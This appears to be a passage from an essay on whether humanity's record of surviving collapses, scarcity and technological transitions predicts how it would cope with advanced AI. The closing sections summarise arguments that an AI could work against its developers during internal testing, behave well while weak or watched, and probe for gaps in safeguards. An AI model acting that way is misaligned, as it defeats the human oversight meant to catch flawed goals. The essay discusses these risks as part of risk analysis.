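### Would survivors of a collapse die out?

A hazard rate for global catastrophe does not cover what would happen afterwards. Humanity could recover from a collapse, survive without ever recovering, or dwindle to nothing. The long record of human survival is more useful for judging these outcomes than it was for judging the chance of nuclear war, because for nearly all of that time people lived without electricity, and mostly without farms.

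The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considered whether survivors would die out within about a generation. She used three cases, starting from a world of eight billion people:

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
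| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She doubts that the first case would cause collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects that hunger and violence would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million, killing almost as many people as the initial disaster.

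These judgements depend partly on how many survivors humanity would need to recover. Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population with enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth is 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women. A smaller group might still survive. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without a damaged climate.

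Her main argument is that scattered groups would be unlikely to all die out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. If the same eight million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% risk, the chance is 45%. The number of separate groups therefore matters as well as the number of people.

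The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were a 5% chance of a shared problem that killed every group, such as a contagious disease, the risk of extinction with 800 groups would rise from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20. More groups could not bring it below 5%. Rodriguez thinks such a problem is unlikely because most disasters affect some places more than others. In models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, the Northern Hemisphere cools by 10–30°C but the Southern by 5–10°C, so farming might remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand. But if nearly all the survivors gathered in one such region, a single further shock could threaten them all.

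The last case raises a different problem, because the 800,000 people would be split into bands of ten, each too small on its own. Rodriguez estimates that if people were spread evenly over the land, a band would need to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring bands together. They might avoid one another for fear of infection, but she doubts that thousands of groups would do so for a whole generation.

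### What survivors would need to know

A large group of people could still die out if they couldn't feed themselves. More than 100 members of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died because they did not know how to hunt in a place where the Inuit had lived for millennia. Other well-equipped explorers starved in milder climates, including parts of Australia and Florida.

Rodriguez gives several reasons to expect the survivors of a collapse to fare better. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thinks at least a tenth of them would keep the land and tools they need. Others could learn to farm during a "grace period", living on stored food and using the fuel, medicine and equipment left behind. She roughly estimates that supplies would last billions of people no more than about a year, but could last a much smaller population a decade or longer. She also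 found that a popular survival manual contained almost all the knowledge the explorers had lacked.

The grace period matters a great deal because following a book's instructions during a famine is harder than finding them. Its length is uncertain, because Rodriguez assumed that people would eat food before it spoiled, and fighting could use up supplies. She calls these calculations very rough and reports spending only an hour or two on several of the questions, drawing partly on popular books and interviews. Yet 80,000 Hours, in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, introduced her as perhaps the person who had studied the subject longest. Her conclusion is reasonable, but very little research supports it.

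### From survival to recovery

Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. Rodriguez cites an estimate that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers. If humanity stayed at that level forever, it would have avoided extinction but not existential catastrophe. The long record is less reassuring about recovery than about survival, since people went most of the past 200,000 years without farming.

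However, survivors would not have to start from the beginning, as the video channel A Happier World argues in its summary of a chapter by MacAskill. If 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike the people of that time, they would have libraries, machines to take apart and copy, and probably some engineers and chemists. The channel concludes that they would probably rebuild industry, though it might take centuries. Its main reservation is that they would probably need coal before they could make renewable energy equipment, and people are using up the coal that is easiest to reach. If people burn the rest before a collapse, survivors could lack the energy to rebuild.

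In a comment on the video, Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, said that extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse for later progress than today's. A rebuilt civilisation might have as many people and machines as the present one and still have a poorer chance of a very good future.

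## Past transitions, and whether they are a guide to new ones

Humanity's long survival shows that people have coped with many dangers, but not how they coped or who suffered. Economists, archaeologists and historians have studied particular transitions more closely. People who expect humanity to muddle through often point to predicted disasters that never happened, and the best-known examples concern food and raw materials.

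### Famine and the price of metals

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus warned that population would inevitably outgrow the food supply, and that growing more food would only prolong the cycle of famine and poverty. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* describes Malthus as the forerunner of several twentieth-century writers, including the American biologist Paul Ehrlich. New crops and farming techniques had fed a growing population in the nineteenth century, but Ehrlich believed that the limit had been reached by his own time.

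In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), reports that the world's population instead grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while the food available per person rose by more than a third and life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73.

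Ehrlich said that action would come too late, so his forecast doesn't fit the defence sometimes made of failed warnings, that they prevented the disaster by prompting people to act. He was wrong about both the famine and how well people could adapt. His mistake could also have done harm if governments had followed his advice, since he recommended population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

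Ehrlich's dispute with the economist Julian Simon led to a more formal test. Simon thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, and in 1980 he bet that the prices of any raw materials Ehrlich chose would not rise. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They agreed that after ten years the loser would pay the change in value, adjusted for inflation, of a basket that started with $200 worth of each metal. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

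The bet is still a standard anecdote in economics textbooks, but one decade is a small sample. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won in every ten-year and 25-year period between 1900 and 2008. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) compared prices at the start and end of each decade, treating each metal as a separate bet.

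| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original bet, 1980–1990 | Simon wins $576 |
| 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6%, with an average gain of 12.8% |
| 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 59.5%, with an average gain of 15.0% |
| Each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | Each man wins about half |

The decade of the bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's metals. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully.

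But these results don't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. The 99 periods overlap so much that they provide only about ten decades of separate evidence. The record also ends in 2008, after a boom that made its last ten-year and 25-year periods the best for Ehrlich. And an average gain of 12.8% doesn't mean that prices were trending upward. If a price climbs from $100 to $150 in one decade and falls back to $100 in the next, the two changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8% even though the price ends where it began.

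Our World in Data considers the long-run trend a better test, and that trend favours Simon. The five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives mining companies a reason to look for more and manufacturers a reason to use less.

That process depends on someone having to pay the higher price. Even for metals, Lawn (2010) objects in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, so they might not show that all of them were running out together. The atmosphere often has no price. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including rising temperatures, more carbon dioxide and less cropland per person. Simon refused. Desrochers, Geloso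 and Szurmak found in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead in the first decade on the trends that can be measured.

Simon refused because his predictions were about human welfare. He compared the offer to answering a forecast about athletes' performances with a bet on the condition of the track. The distinction is fair, and both sides could be right over ten years if people live longer while the environment gets worse. A ten-year bet can't show whether the environmental damage will eventually shorten lives.

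### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is a less comfortable precedent than the scarcity cases, which make adaptation look almost painless. It made Britain much richer, but many workers waited decades for their share. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

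The gap was widest in the early nineteenth century, as these yearly growth rates show:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

On these figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have reached 45 without any rise in the average real wage.

Allen explains the pause and its end with a growth model in which people save out of profits and rents. New machinery raised the demand for capital and therefore the return on it, from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and once they had built up enough capital to make full use of the new technology, further growth raised wages too. Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn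 Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these were probably incidental, because his model reproduces the pattern without them.

Allen's account implies that workers' share of national income fell. That share equals the real wage divided by output per worker, so if wages grow by 12% while output per worker grows by 46%, the share falls to about 77% of its earlier level. Allen estimates that it fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth.

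Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes this part of the story. He corrects the rise in output per worker to 39% and notes that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives a wage rise of 18%. More importantly, he objects that the prices of what workers bought and what they made moved differently. Suppose a mill pays a weaver the same money wage while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The mill must now sell twice as much cloth to cover her wage, but the wage buys her no more bread, so her living standard has stagnated even though the mill's owner isn't keeping a larger share.

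Crafts measured wages against the prices of everything Britain produced and found that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. In Allen's data, it fell to 44.4%. Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share of income, but in his figures that growth came at the expense of landowners.

Even on Crafts' figures, workers' living standards rose only about half as fast as output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Two other sets of estimates, which he considers no better, put the rise in real earnings at 35% and 46.5%, the higher of which would close the gap with output. Population was also growing more than twice as fast as the old economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts calculates that without the new technology, this growth would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by nearly 12%.

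The pause appears in the usual wage estimates, but its size and cause remain uncertain. Crafts warns economists against using it as a model for AI, because he finds no sign that machines greatly reduced labour's share of income. Allen argues that wages caught up because a growing economy still needed workers. That might not happen after a transition in which machines could do nearly all the work.

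### Recovery over thousands of years

Archaeologists can compare many more cases, though in much less detail. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compiled radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years. More dated remains from a period suggest a larger population. The team found 154 downturns, in which the number of dates fell well below the expected growth path. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

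They scored each recovery with the formula

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the level of activity when the downturn began, x is the lowest level and e is the level at the end. If activity falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 75, the score is 2 × 50 / (50 + 25) − 1, or about 0.33. A full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median score was 0.64, so about 78% of the lost activity had returned by the end of the downturn. Only about a third of the downturns cut activity by more than half, but 86% ended with activity below its starting level.

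The most hopeful finding was that populations that had more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered faster. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors may have passed on useful knowledge, built better infrastructure or strengthened ties with neighbours. Farming and herding societies had more downturns than most others, so the same way of life may have made people both more vulnerable and more resilient.

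The measure of frequency makes this finding less secure. The team divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn would count as 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. Short downturns almost automatically get high frequency scores, and they also give a population less time to shrink. Some of the apparent benefit of experience could therefore come from short downturns being milder.

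The team also left out studies that found no downturn, and populations that died out early are less likely to have left enough remains to be included. The record is therefore most useful for studying how surviving populations recovered. The median downturn lasted 98 years, longer than anyone who was an adult when it began would have lived.

Adapting to one danger could also increase another. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers in Greenland, who turned to a narrow diet of seafood when crops became unreliable. This protected them against a bad harvest but left them more exposed to the long-term cooling of the North Atlantic. An observer who judged the settlement by its first few successes would have been too confident about its future.

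### When states end

A population can survive the end of the state that governs it. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used statistical methods from research on human ageing to study how long states last. They sampled 324 pre-modern states from the past five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, but they found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. Some states lasted for millennia.

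This pattern differs from both simple possibilities in the theoretical debate, a constant hazard and one that falls as a civilisation matures. The researchers think states lose resilience from within, so a drought or invasion that a young state would survive can destroy an older one. Surviving many shocks is then poor evidence that a state will survive the next, at least during its first two centuries.

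Modern states have science, mass education and far more wealth, so the pattern may not apply to them. Marten Scheffer, the lead author, told the University of Exeter that people should not expect modern societies to be immune, since unfairness and scarcity can still cause unrest. According to the university's account, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. A forecaster would have to decide whether a society that changed that much had muddled through or had ended and been replaced.

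Luke Kemp, a co-author of the study, uses the term "Goliath" in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) for a society in which a few people dominate the rest through control of resources and force. He argues that the collapse of such a society was often bad for its rulers but good for many of its subjects, who escaped taxes, forced labour and conscription. One piece of evidence is that skeletons from after the fall of the Western Roman Empire are taller on average than earlier ones, which suggests better diets or less disease.

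Average height is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the people who died in a collapse. A smaller population may also have had more land per person. Still, Kemp's argument is a useful correction to histories that treat the survival of a state as the survival of its people.

Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse for ordinary people than most past ones were. When an ancient state fell, most people could return to farming or move beyond its reach. Today most people depend on distant suppliers for food and energy, nearly all of the world belongs to one connected economy, and governments have nuclear weapons.

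### Preventing a disaster and escaping one

In most of the cases so far, people adapted after trouble had begun. Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known example of governments acting before most of the harm had occurred. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the gases.

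They then tightened the limits several times, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. In a simulation NASA scientists published in 2009, about two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without such controls. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, but Antarctic ozone will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s because the gases stay in the air for decades.

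Scientists found the mechanism early, others kept measuring ozone, companies developed alternatives, and governments revised the treaty as the evidence improved. But luck also helped. Nobody had predicted the Antarctic hole, and it appeared while there was still time to act. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Because bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, severe losses might then have spread around the world in the 1970s, before chemists understood the cause.

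Luck played a larger part in avoiding nuclear war. In October 1962, the officers of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it, though witnesses disagree about how close they came. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training program into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered it.

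In each of these incidents, a person or a second source of information stopped the mistake. That is some evidence that the safeguards work, since the systems did leave room for human judgement. But it doesn't show that a safe ending was nearly certain each time, because ten incidents that each had a 90% chance of ending safely would all do so about 35% of the time.

Governments also learned from the near misses. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. This deliberate prevention is better evidence of an ability to adapt than the fact that no torpedo was fired. A forecaster who counts every avoided disaster as an adaptation will overestimate how well people would handle the next one.

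### When the record is a good guide

The histories suggest that past adaptation is a reasonable guide to a new transition when four conditions hold. People must be able to survive a failure and see that it has happened, respond fast enough to keep pace with the change, and reverse their mistakes. Those who have to adapt must also keep enough power to do so. The table applies these conditions to four of the cases.

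| Case | Failures survivable and visible | Responses fast enough | Errors reversible | Affected people keep power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and metals | Yes, through shortages and rising prices | Yes | Mostly | Farmers, firms and buyers could all respond |
| Industrial Revolution | Yes | Only after decades | Slowly | Most workers could not vote, but employers needed them |
| Ozone loss | Yes, once scientists measured it | Yes, but with little time to spare | Over several decades | Governments could limit the gases |
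| Nuclear war | False alarms were; a full war might not be | Sometimes only minutes to decide | No | The decision rests with very few people |

The first condition matters most because history largely records whether people succeeded in the end. Suppose people have a two-in-three chance of solving a new kind of problem each time they try. If they can survive failures and try up to five times, their chance of success is about 99.6%. If the first failure is fatal, it is 67%. An excellent record on problems where people could try again would therefore greatly overstate their chances on a problem where the first failure is fatal.

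People can learn from a failure they survive only if they notice it. Farmers can see a poor harvest, but nobody could detect ozone loss until someone had a reason to measure it. How quickly people must respond also depends on the danger. The treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about them. That was soon enough for gases that accumulate over decades, but a response that slow would be useless against an attack that takes half an hour.

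The Industrial Revolution shows why power should be a separate condition. British workers had few political rights in 1830, but factories could not run without them, so they had leverage because they could strike, leave for a better employer or emigrate. As *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, a transition that removed the need for human labour could remove that leverage.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and knowing how those cases turned out may have influenced which conditions were chosen. They don't yield a probability, and a transition could meet some of them and fail others, as industrialisation did. They are most useful for identifying what people disagree about when they cite history to support opposing views.

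### Is AI a normal technology?

The dispute over AI is largely about whether these conditions hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society roughly as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool that people control, with effects that spread over decades, not because they think it unimportant.

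Their main reason is that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes can do serious harm to adopt AI even more slowly. If they are right, people will see AI fail in many small ways before anyone relies on it for the most dangerous tasks, and regulators will have time to respond.

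They apply the same reasoning to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. A system that badly misreads its instructions should fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. They recommend making society more resilient through better defences and more knowledge in government, because nobody can predict which failures will matter. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure.

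Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that engineers usually learn by trial and error, but argue that this can't work for an AI able to overpower humanity, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do this, and the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch. They add that developers create modern AI systems through training and don't fully understand the result, so they can't check a system's goals by inspecting its design.

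Electrification and ozone protection support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since people had time to find problems and correct them. Nuclear war is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. We can't tell from history which comparison is better, because that depends on what advanced AI systems will be able to do and how suddenly they will gain those abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to the no-second-try argument is that capability is different from power. However clever a system is, it can act on the world only through the access that people give it or that it takes. People can restrict that access, monitor the system and secure the computers and laboratories it might attack. Safety then rests on many layers of protection, most of which people can test and repair, so a flaw in the system's goals need not be fatal. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares wrongly treat a long series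 of steps as a single one.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection if the danger begins with the developer. In the story they use to illustrate their argument, an AI system starts to work against its makers during a test inside the company, before the public has used it. They also doubt that small failures would give reliable warnings. A system that understood its situation might behave well while it was weak or being watched, so its good behavior would not prove that its goals were good. The protections would then have to withstand an opponent looking for gaps in them, unlike the protections against ozone loss.

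The replies point to a gap in each side's case. Ordinary firms could be slow to adopt AI while developers still fail to control their most advanced systems. And even if a sufficiently powerful system would leave no second chance, many survivable failures could come before it. The most relevant evidence would be whether developers can find serious faults in weaker systems and fix the causes, and whether those fixes keep working as the systems become stronger.

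Past transitions are therefore a better guide to some effects of AI than to others. Lost jobs, false information and poor decisions by automated systems are mostly visible and survivable, and people can correct many of them if they keep political and economic power. Experience with earlier technologies is useful evidence about these problems, though it includes decades in which many workers gained little. It is much weaker evidence about a loss of control to AI systems, which people might not notice in time and might be unable to reverse.
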